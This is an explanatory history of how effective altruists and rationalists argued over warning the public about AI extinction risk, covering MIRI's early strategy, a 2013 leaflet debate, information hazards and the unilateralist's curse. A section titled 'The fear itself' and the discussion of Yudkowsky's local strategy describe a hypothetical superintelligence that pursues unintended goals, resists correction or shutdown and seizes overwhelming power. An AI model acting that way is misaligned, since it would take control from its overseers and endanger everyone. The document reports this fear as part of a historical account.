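# How effective altruists and rationalists have argued over warning the public about extinction risk from AI

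## The two communities and the choice between persuading insiders and persuading the public

Effective altruism and the rationality community are two overlapping movements that grew up between about 2006 and 2011, mostly on the internet, at Oxford and around San Francisco. Many of their members came to believe, well before politicians took any interest, that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Until about 2022, most of these members preferred to raise the risk with researchers, company leaders and officials, usually in private, and doubted that warning the public was wise. Some of their colleagues disagreed throughout. The disagreement became public from 2022, and by December 2026 leading organisations were asking ordinary people to speak out.

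### Two movements with a shared worry

Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with their money and time, and then to act on the answer. The philosopher William MacAskill led the drafting of the most widely accepted definition. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, explains two features of it that matter for AI. Effective altruists aim to do as much good as possible, so they choose the better cause over one that is merely worthwhile. They also count everyone's wellbeing equally, as a working assumption. The definition doesn't mention technology, and the early movement cared mainly about poverty and disease. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when MacAskill and Toby Ord, both at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can,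 whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities.

The rationality community centres on LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. LessWrong's stated purpose is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Its members study the systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases, and they like to state beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Their core text is a long series of essays by Yudkowsky known as the Sequences. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risks, lists openness to inconvenient truths among the community's values. That value makes members' later reticence towards the public more surprising, and it helps explain why some of them never accepted that reticence.

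The two groups share people and ideas, but according to the forum essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* ("EA" is short for effective altruism or effective altruist), most people who identify with one do not identify with the other. A quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey called themselves effective altruists, and 7 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Ten years earlier LessWrong's share was 39 per cent, higher than any other source's, so rationalists played a larger part in forming the movement than one would guess from the present overlap.

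The two communities came to worry about AI in different ways. For the rationalists, the worry about AI came first. Yudkowsky founded an institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he concluded that such a system might not share human values. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts his essays on reasoning among his efforts to build a field of research on that problem. A reader who came to LessWrong to learn about probability therefore encountered the argument about AI almost at once.

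Effective altruists came to focus on extinction risk from AI by comparing causes. The movement's largest funder still ranks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. These measure how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. Extinction would kill everyone alive and rule out everyone who might have lived later, and hardly anyone was working to prevent it, so even a modest probability that AI would cause it could put AI near the top of the list. Effective altruists also borrowed from the rationalists. One complaint recorded in *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* is that they took key ideas from odd corners of the internet while disdaining the people they found there.

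By 2024, AI risk had become a central concern among effective altruists. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70 per cent of roughly 1,850 respondents to that year's EA Survey rated risks from AI a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty. The most engaged members rated AI higher, while respondents more willing to defer to mainstream experts rated it lower.

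### The fear itself

The fear is that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, before anyone has mastered alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Such a system might pursue some other goal, and because it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, it could resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. Humanity might then lose control of its future for good, or die out because the system's goal required the resources people need to live. Researchers call this an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

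People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how likely it is. MIRI now calls extinction "the default outcome" and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Campos and Schiff describe a more hopeful group that gained influence from 2015, around the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. Its members thought the technical problems were easier to solve and expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn.

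How hopeful people were does not fully explain whether they worked with AI companies or appealed to the public. By MIRI's own account, its leaders had become pessimistic about their research by 2020, but they turned to addressing a broad audience only in 2023, after the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

### The organisations

Eight organisations recur throughout the dispute.

- MIRI, in Berkeley, California, was among the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, and moved from technical research to public warning.
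- The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the effective altruism community and runs its main conferences.
- 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do the most good with their careers.
- Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directs the giving of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its support for AI safety to 2015.
- The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, brings researchers together at conferences and published the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development.
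- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- PauseAI organises protests and letter-writing for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.
- ControlAI campaigns against the building of superintelligence, both by briefing legislators and by asking members of the public to contact them.

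Not all of these organizations are strictly effective altruist or rationalist. The Future of Life Institute formally endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism, as MacAskill notes, while MIRI's Nate Soares and Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky endorsed it only as individuals. People outside the movement rarely make such distinctions, and they made little difference when Trump administration officials began attacking "effective altruism" by name in 2026.

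### Inside game and outside game

Campaigners call it an inside game when they seek change through private advice, jobs and relationships within companies, governments and expert circles, and an outside game when they seek it through the press, protest, petitions, campaigns and voters.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is an example of the inside game. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits safety advocates working within regulatory bodies with championing two of the Act's requirements, transparency and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. As an example of the outside game, the article describes the activist Michael Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind in 2025. Trazzi had found a one-day protest too easy for a company to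 ignore.

Much activity falls between persuading insiders and persuading the public. The Center for AI Safety's statement was a very public warning, but Campos and Schiff attribute much of its press coverage to its signatories, who included the heads of most leading AI companies. Getting those signatures required good relations inside the industry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has therefore placed the tactics on a spectrum.

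Publishing something is weak evidence of whether a person is trying to persuade insiders or the public. Yudkowsky wrote about AI on open websites for years, and MIRI helped run an annual conference on the future of technology, but neither had much to do with getting large numbers of people to pressure a company or a legislature. Most of the two communities avoided seeking that kind of pressure, and the argument of the following years was largely about whether to seek it.

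Both sides of that argument appeal to the Overton window, the range of views that a person can state in public life without others dismissing them as absurd. For a long time, the claim that AI might kill everyone was well outside it. One can conclude that respected experts should introduce the claim gradually, because a clumsy campaign would make it look like a crank's obsession, or equally that the window moves only when people express views outside it often enough.

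### What kind of norm it was

Among effective altruists and rationalists, opposition to warning the public was a preference rather than a written rule. It was strong in some offices and friendships and weak in others, and people conveyed it through advice, funding decisions and disapproval.

Advice was unusually influential in a movement whose members ask one another how to spend their working lives. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named any other influence, and 45 per cent named personal contact with other effective altruists. When such sources recommend research or government work, a young person who might have become an organiser takes a job in a laboratory or a ministry instead, without anyone having to forbid campaigning.

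Money was concentrated too. Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk in the mid-2010s and had made $330 million of grants in the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. They call it the field's main grantmaker and say its strategic preferences spread through everything it funded. Would-be campaigners it turned down could carry on, but had few other places to ask for money. Campos and Schiff also suggest that close ties between the philanthropists and the AI companies may have made some projects too hostile to the industry to fund. They cite no particular refusal, so this suggestion still needs to be checked against actual cases.

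Disapproval is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. It was often a concern about "weirdness points", the idea that people can voice only so many strange opinions before listeners stop taking them seriously. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* reports that effective altruists accuse rationalists of wasting their weirdness points, while rationalists accuse effective altruists of caring too much about image and respectability. Some of the disapproval was blunter. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that some people in AI safety are "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public. Rogers added that others more reasonably worry that public involvement would make AI a partisan issue.

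### How to find evidence of an unwritten norm

Because there is no rule to quote, a historian has to rely on what people wrote at the time, what they later remembered, and where the money and staff went.

A forum post or strategy memo from the 2010s is useful because its writer did not know how things would turn out, but it speaks only for that writer. Many people on these forums say explicitly that they are not writing for their employers. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* opens with such a disclaimer. The surviving record is also skewed towards people who enjoyed arguing in public, who were presumably the least inclined to discretion, because advice given in private conversation went unrecorded. Surveys cover more people but do not remove the skew. MacAskill cautions that anyone who wished could answer the 2017 EA Survey, and treats its figures as suggestive only.

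Recollections fill some of the gaps, but they sometimes conflict. In an appeal to donors at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research towards building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. According to its own history page, however, the founders first set out to hasten such AI and changed course between 2000 and 2003. Campos and Schiff put the change in 2005. Accounts also differ on when effective altruism was named. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* places it in 2012, whereas MacAskill gives 3 December 2011 and lists the seventeen people who took part. If memories are unreliable where nobody has anything to gain, they deserve more caution on whether insiders discouraged public warnings, since those who now campaign have a motive to remember discouragement and those who stayed inside have a motive to remember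 prudence.

Budgets and job titles are harder to revise in hindsight. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and MIRI began expanding its communications team only in 2024. This is solid evidence that priorities changed but much weaker evidence of a norm, because a grant doesn't show why the funder chose it. A funder may pass over public campaigns because publicity looks dangerous, because research looks like better value, or because nobody competent has applied.

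Campos and Schiff offer another explanation, which does not involve disapproval of public campaigns. The field's founders framed AI risk as a technical problem, and if the solution is advanced computer science, the public can do little to help. If this explanation is right, few people proposed a campaign in the first place. A foundation's financial accounts would look much the same whether people objected to campaigns or rarely proposed them. Distinguishing the two would require a record of someone proposing to go to the public and of the objections they received.

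## 2000 to 2013: recruiting a few capable people

In a 2013 LessWrong post titled *MIRI strategy*, a user asked why MIRI had never produced a leaflet to persuade ordinary people that AI was dangerous. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied. By then the institute had been trying to win people over for thirteen years and had concluded that a few unusually able recruits would help more than an alarmed public.

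### From hastening AI to making it safe

MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, originally aimed to hasten AI. It assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, so there was nothing to warn the public about. But in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky left open whether such a mind would help or harm the world, and described the design features he thought would make it benevolent. By about 2003 the institute had turned to making AI "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for what people now call aligned.

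Once Yudkowsky saw the danger, he set out to build the safe version himself. In a talk that appeared online in 2011, he explained that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us." Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, had already suggested in a 2004 message that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". Dai quotes the message in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

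People who knew MIRI disagree about how central its plan to build a superhuman AI was. One commenter on Dai's post, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered a broader programme of technical research, creating a public intellectual field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. MIRI's 2013 bylaws, a compromise between Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, committed it to research, raising awareness and giving advice, and to building a superhuman AI only "as necessary".

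The institute had also tried direct appeals. According to Muehlhauser's reply in *MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky spent the early years talking to people about AI and attracted people interested in future technology, who responded more or less randomly to his basic arguments. So he began writing about how to think carefully, in the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction. These drew readers who wanted to think better, and Muehlhauser said such readers were much more likely to do something useful when the institute later presented the case about AI. Building this community was MIRI's main work from about 2006 to 2012, so the rationality movement was partly a way to recruit people, adopted after public appeals had disappointing results.

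### Strategies for everyone, for a majority and for a few

Yudkowsky had a theoretical reason for wanting few recruits as well as a practical one. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or legislators, to act a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task. When Yudkowsky was drafting the chapter in 2006, he could find no major works on catastrophic risk from AI to cite.

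He thought unanimous strategies were impossible. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but they take decades, depend on luck and the public's willingness to listen, and require people to devote their whole lives to them. Histories also make them look easier than they are, because historians pass over the many movements that came to nothing. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing politics across the globe.

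For AI, however, the choice between a majoritarian and a local strategy did not depend only on how much effort each would take. A majoritarian strategy can work only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and Yudkowsky regarded whether one can as a fact about AI that people cannot choose. If one badly designed system could do only limited damage, most researchers would build safe ones and learn from each other's successes, and legislators could help by requiring them to publish their safety plans.

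Yudkowsky, however, thought that an AI able to improve itself would probably make sudden jumps in intelligence, after which it might need only days to acquire overwhelming physical power. The first AI to do this would determine the outcome for everyone. Under that assumption, persuading 99 of the world's 100 AI projects to be careful would give no protection against the hundredth. But a single team that built a Friendly AI first could use it to protect everyone, without any need for mass persuasion.

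He admitted that he had no confirmed theory for calculating how fast AI would improve, and defended his choice by comparing the two possible mistakes. If a group prepared for a sudden jump and progress turned out to be slow, it could switch to a majoritarian strategy with its technical work intact, whereas it would lose everything if it had counted on slow progress and the jump came.

The argument leaves out that public opinion could have helped a careful team by delaying its rivals, since such a team can finish first only if careless teams are slow. Yudkowsky knew this, but he classed slowing a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy and thought that halting one usually required unanimity. He rejected public pressure because he thought it very hard to produce. That judgement could change if the public proved easier to reach than he supposed, and at MIRI it did change in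 2023.

Dai argued that the local strategy was bad even given what people knew at the time, because no small team could have checked its own work well enough to justify switching the system on, and most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted the team to try. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Dai's post, thought the plan's defenders had always considered it very bad, but less bad than the alternatives. He argued that a large international project would overlook the same hidden dangers and give somebody the same enormous power.

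### Politics and the habit of taking sides

Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning gave readers another reason to distrust campaigns, namely that they damage the campaigner's own thinking. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published in February 2007, he argued that because being on the losing side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed, people evolved to treat such arguments as fights for survival, and now bring the same instincts to debates about the minimum wage. "Arguments are soldiers", he wrote, meaning that once people know their side, they feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because admitting a weak point feels like treachery. In his view, even people who weigh evidence fairly in their scientific work stop doing so when a political party has a position on the question.

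His practical advice was only that writers who want to teach reasoning should avoid examples from current politics. He complained about a stock problem in AI textbooks in which students decide whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He thought the example distracts students and makes the Republicans among them feel unwelcome. He said he didn't want readers to be apolitical, and he called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality. The essay doesn't discuss campaigns about AI.

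Yet someone could easily extend it to campaigns, since a campaign needs a side, a slogan and some reticence about the weak points in its own case. Another essay of 2007, *The Bottom Line*, imagines a person hired to argue that a particular box contains a diamond, who writes that conclusion at the foot of the page and then fills the space above with reasons. The reasons, however clever, have no bearing on where the diamond is. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI also called it a serious error to start from a conclusion and look for neutral-seeming reasoning that leads to it. A reader who had absorbed this might well hesitate to write a leaflet, because leaflet writers know their conclusion before they start.

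By 2011 some members of LessWrong had gone further than the essay and dismissed politics as mostly worthless. In a thread that began with the comment *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*, one participant objected that courts also look for the truth by setting two sides against each other, so by the same reasoning the forum would have to call law a mind-killer too and stop discussing the Amanda Knox murder case. Another member found it odd that people could debate how a superintelligence should weigh everyone's values and expect never to reach a political controversy.

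### What was safe to discuss

The institute's staff discussed publicity as a question of strategy. Muehlhauser opened a series of posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), with a list of questions that he wanted LessWrong readers to help answer. One was which open problems are safe to discuss and which are potentially dangerous, an early form of the worry about information hazards. Another was how people concerned about AI should deal with governments and corporations. Two others, whether environmentalists could be won over to the cause and whether any publicity for it could be bad, came from participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference.

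A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, answered the list point by point. The researcher saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most open problems, because so much was already in print, and wanted more contact with policymakers, but regarded anything that made the subject look like "an area for cranks" as bad publicity. The researcher thought that attempts to stop companies from building dangerous AI would probably fail, but that offers to help a company make its systems safer might succeed. In the researcher's experience, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lay in getting AI developers to admit that there might be a safety problem.

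Muehlhauser had similar worries about his own posts. When Dai pressed the institute to publish more of its strategic reasoning, Muehlhauser feared that readers without the background would think he sounded crazy. He also expected to learn more from spending an hour each with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano than from four hours of writing for casual readers. His colleague Anna Salamon said that she had used lack of time as an excuse for not doing such writing, and that she had really wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she could not predict.

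### The leaflet

*MIRI strategy* argued that the institute's top priority should be a non-technical leaflet, blog post or video. A convincing explanation might reach a million people, which the post considered more valuable than one new theorem. It would also bring in money, and every additional person it persuaded would be a gain, whereas half-finished mathematics might only bring dangerous AI closer. Twenty minutes of conversation had been enough to persuade the post's author. The post proposed testing drafts on intelligent outsiders, comparing versions, revising until the text stopped improving, and then asking every donor and reader to pass it on. The intended readers included a management consultant and an entrepreneur worth $20 million, so even this proposal fell short of a mass campaign.

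Muehlhauser replied that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but not for MIRI's mission, because the ideas are too unfamiliar and the harm too remote. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing". A follow-up on MIRI's behalf gave a rough estimate that, to find five people who would take useful action, a charity might have to hand out 1,000 pamphlets about wells but 100,000 about self-improving AI. Giving Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel to people at leading universities and technology companies looked like a cheaper way to find such people.

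These figures were guesses, and the post's author immediately saw that the failure of one pamphlet shows little about pamphlets in general. The author also reported having taken less than an hour to persuade intelligent people with no background in the subject. Another commenter added that the institute was far more capable in 2013 than in its early years, and that AI had become a much more common topic.

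Muehlhauser's objection was that a leaflet would be a waste of effort. The claim that it would do harm came from other people in the thread, who made it in several ways:

- If groups like Greenpeace took up the issue, a bright student at MIT might first hear of the danger from someone he regarded as a Luddite, and dismiss it.
- Bad arguments against genetically modified food had led many self-described sceptics to defend the whole technology, and bad arguments about AI could do the same.
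- American regulators had made headway on mercury pollution, which few people fought over, and much less on carbon emissions, which had become a partisan cause.
- The public might overreact and then lose interest, which one commenter thought far worse than obscurity.

Defenders of publicity answered that the aim was to make the public worry. If large numbers of people feared AI, universities and companies would have to respond, even if some of the arguments were poor. One defender asked whether anybody would be investing in clean energy if climate change had stayed obscure. When one commenter cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as a warning against overexposure, another replied that Google had just made him a director of engineering.

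Expectations about when superhuman AI would arrive also affected the argument. One opponent of mass appeals recalled that LessWrong's median forecast was after 2100, and thought thirty years was a reasonable planning horizon, long enough to build a movement of careful thinkers first. That plan made little sense for anyone who expected superhuman AI within ten years.

The thread is some evidence that people objected to public campaigns rather than merely failing to propose them. Somebody did propose one, and others objected that it would not work and that it would backfire. But the participants were a self-selected group on one forum, and nobody there forbade anything. One advocate of publicity announced that he and others were about ready to start a chain letter on their own.

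### Publicity for chosen audiences

The institute never hid its views. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, set out the case. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over dozens of posts on an open blog about how suddenly AI might overtake humanity. The institute published the whole exchange as a book in 2013, even though Hanson doubted the sudden jump on which its strategy depended. Muehlhauser gave a 25-minute talk on AI risk at Facebook and two smaller technology companies, and spent time promoting *Our Final Invention*, a popular book on the danger by the journalist James Barrat. But the institute's effort went into reaching programmers, academics and donors.

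The Singularity Summit brought such people together, with some unintended results. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, met the investor Peter Thiel around that year's Summit. Thiel, already a donor to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first backers. Dai, citing a press account, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them, and says he has been unable to find out why. According to the same account, Legg's interest in human-level AI began with a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to speed up its development.

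Dai believes that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired DeepMind and later OpenAI to join a race. In the comments on Dai's post, Byrnes doubts that Hassabis ever saw MIRI as a competitor, since DeepMind's technical approach was very different. Byrnes finds it more plausible that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions sped up AI, though they also helped create the field of alignment. Either way, the introduction to Thiel was a private contact between a handful of people, so keeping to a small, capable audience did not prevent the institute from helping a company that would build more powerful AI.

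In the spring of 2013, after consulting more than twenty advisers, MIRI narrowed its work further. It said in a strategy statement, quoted in a timeline in the comments on Dai's post, that it would "put less effort into public outreach" and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, had taken over the Summit, and the new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the teaching of reasoning.

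That October Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained the new strategy to Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says he wanted to gather a community that does research, and "not so much" one that would influence somebody else. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to a careless project at the last minute. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was engaging the right community. Steinhardt thought that safety researchers faced a trade-off between doing more technical work, so that developers could add safety late, and doing less of it but persuading many more developers to design for safety from the start.

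## 2011 to 2017: the arguments against publicity

By 2017, opponents of a public campaign about AI had much better arguments than the guesses made in the dispute over MIRI's leaflet. The arguments came from a large grantmaker, the Centre for Effective Altruism and philosophers at Oxford. Several weren't originally about AI campaigns, but readers worried about AI applied them to their own case.

Caution was the usual view by then, as Zach Freitas-Groff found when he questioned it. He was an effective altruist who believed in collective action, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had persuaded him that AI was among the most pressing problems. In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute sent a United Nations arms conference an open letter about autonomous weapons. In *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) wondered whether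 governments would listen to experts without public pressure. A week later he posted the replies he had received in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. He reported that most people working on AI safety thought only research was useful for the time being, and that "even outreach to elites should wait".

### Warnings that advertise AI's power

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Two of his types fit AI well. An idea hazard arises when an idea is dangerous even without details. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already in print, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to search through, and loud discussion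 of one shortens the search. If a country talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viral weapons are worth developing.

The argument about AI is that anyone who warns that it could overpower humanity also tells people how powerful it could be. Some governments and companies would pay more attention to the power than the danger. They would start building AI, or build it faster, for fear that a rival would get there first, and the race would leave less time to make AI safe.

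In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist concerned with reducing future suffering, discussed a friend's worry that governments might start an arms race sooner if the idea of one became widely known. Tomasik found some support in a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed superhuman AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent its creation, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

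Tomasik considered promoting international cooperation without saying that AI was the reason, but his gut feeling was that talking about AI was "not too risky". He reasoned that films had already made the idea of powerful AI familiar. Governments could hardly agree on limits to a technology, or check that others kept to them, without knowing what it was. If they thought about it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less cause to panic. He also suspected that a race between two governments might be safer than one among a dozen private developers, because governments can sign a treaty.

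He consulted two people privately before posting *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* on LessWrong. A reader still asked whether he had really published an idea before it was settled whether publishing it was wise. Another commenter wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power."

Whether a warning feeds a race to build AI depends on who hears it. An investor or head of research who learns that AI may become very powerful can help build it, but a voter can't. In *To play devil's advocate*, a LessWrong thread from about 2017 on whether to spread awareness of the danger, one participant listed three options: tell nobody, tell only the people close to building human-level AI, or tell everybody. The participant was drawn to the second, yet those people are the best able to act on what they hear about AI's power. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel through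 a private introduction. If warnings helped bring about OpenAI, which the essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* criticized, they did so by reaching a few rich and well-connected people. The argument that warnings feed a race therefore counts at least as heavily against private persuasion as against a public campaign.

Someone else in the thread hoped that world leaders would go on finding the subject ridiculous until researchers had solved alignment: "Maybe we want the issue to remain largely a laughingstock." The ridicule would have to last as long as the research took, even as AI visibly improved. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire because people are drawn to secrets. He listed the possible harms of information without weighing them against its benefits, and he hoped that studying existential risks reduces them on balance.

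*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper by three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, presents a formal model in which public knowledge of the competitors' capabilities can leave everyone better or worse off, depending on how decisive the race is. The model covers knowledge of who is ahead rather than warnings about extinction, but it shows that telling people more about AI does not necessarily make a race worse.

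### The unilateralist's curse

Three Oxford philosophers argued that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so harmful acts happen too often. They called this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples was Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and became a major pest in Australia. The argument circulated as a working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), and was published in its final form as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

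Suppose that N people could each carry out an act whose true value to the world is V. Each person estimates V with an independent random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, each person wrongly judges the act to be good with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now let V be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A person favours the act only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody favours it rises quickly with the number of people:

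| People able to act alone | Chance that at least one wrongly favours the act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In this example, the group goes wrong because only the most hopeful estimate affects the outcome. Nobody is selfish or biased. People are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, and the average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth.

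"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. That may not settle the disagreement, and it doesn't help when they disagree about whether to share the information at all.

People who cannot consult one another can instead discount their own estimates, as careful bidders do because whoever wins an auction has probably overvalued the lot. The right discount depends on how many people could act and on how good such acts usually are. If the true values of such acts are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, four people do best when each acts only on an estimate above 1. For the act worth −1, this cuts the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead from about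 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. An act worth +1 would still go ahead about 94 per cent of the time.

A person can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. The paper suggests obeying existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In the example, a vote would go wrong only if at least three of the five people made the same mistake. The chance of that is about 3 per cent, compared with a 58 per cent chance of a mistake when anyone can act alone.

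This principle seems to apply well to public warnings about AI. Many people can write an article or talk to a journalist, and none of them can take it back. Someone who wants to go public, but sees that most of their informed colleagues have chosen not to, has reason to suspect that they are unusually optimistic about the result. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that disputes the principle, observes that people on LessWrong bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

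But the table assumes that the act is harmful, so it cannot be used to decide whether warning the public is harmful. It also assumes that people's errors are independent. Members of the two communities had read the same essays and often knew one another, so they probably shared many of their errors. If five people shared all their errors, they would behave like one person. The chance that at least one of them acted wrongly would fall to 16 per cent, but a vote would also go wrong 16 per cent of the time, so deferring to the group would not help.

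### Whether shared silence escapes the curse

The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four think is good. Bostrom and his colleagues treat such cases as formally the same problem, with the sign of the act's value reversed. If an act is worth +1 and each of five people can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly vetoes it is again 58 per cent.

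A public campaign can resemble either case. A newspaper article needs only one willing writer, but a serious campaign needs money, staff and some credible experts, and in the mid-2010s there were few places to find them. Where a project needed the approval of a particular funder or senior figure, the most cautious of these people had something close to a veto. Agreeing to keep quiet would then have put the group at risk of the opposite mistake, failing to run a campaign that was worth running.

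Much also depends on who gets a vote. The philosophers mostly imagine a vote among the people able to act, but they admit there may be moral grounds for including everyone the act would affect. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody can ask the public whether it wants to hear about a danger without mentioning the danger. A group that stays silent can only guess what people would say, and it is at least plausible that most would want to know.

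"The Unilateralist's Curse" also answers an objection based on Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, and if the principle of conformity would have stopped Ellsberg, it looks like a bad principle. The paper replies that the principle might not have stopped him if outsiders had a vote, since many of them would have favoured the leak. It adds that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage.

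They also conceded that conformity does harm in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone, because it makes them more reluctant. They thought modern science probably did not have that problem, since it rewards originality. Effective altruists and rationalists who worried about AI may well have had it, at least about publicity, because the usual advice was already to hold back. If so, the curse gave them a weaker reason for silence than the table suggests.

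AI developers can also suffer from the curse. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the company most confident that its system is safe will build one first, even if all of them mean well. The paper's remedies include laws and open deliberation, which are hard to get while the people who see the danger say little about it.

### What the media do to complicated ideas

In May 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism explained why it had become sceptical of the mass media. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan 2017) defines fidelity as how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan describes effective altruism as many connected and qualified ideas, which some media cannot convey without removing the qualifications. The audience then learns something similar to effective altruism but different, and passes that on.

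Vaughan's example was earning to give, taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. MacAskill had published a fifteen-page philosophy paper on the idea, and a colleague had written a hundred-page thesis. When MacAskill and others gave interviews about it, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan proposed judging a medium by how many ideas it can convey, how deeply it can explore them, how much useful feedback it allows, and whether people are open to changing their minds. A long conversation in person does well by these criteria, and a political argument on Twitter fails all four.

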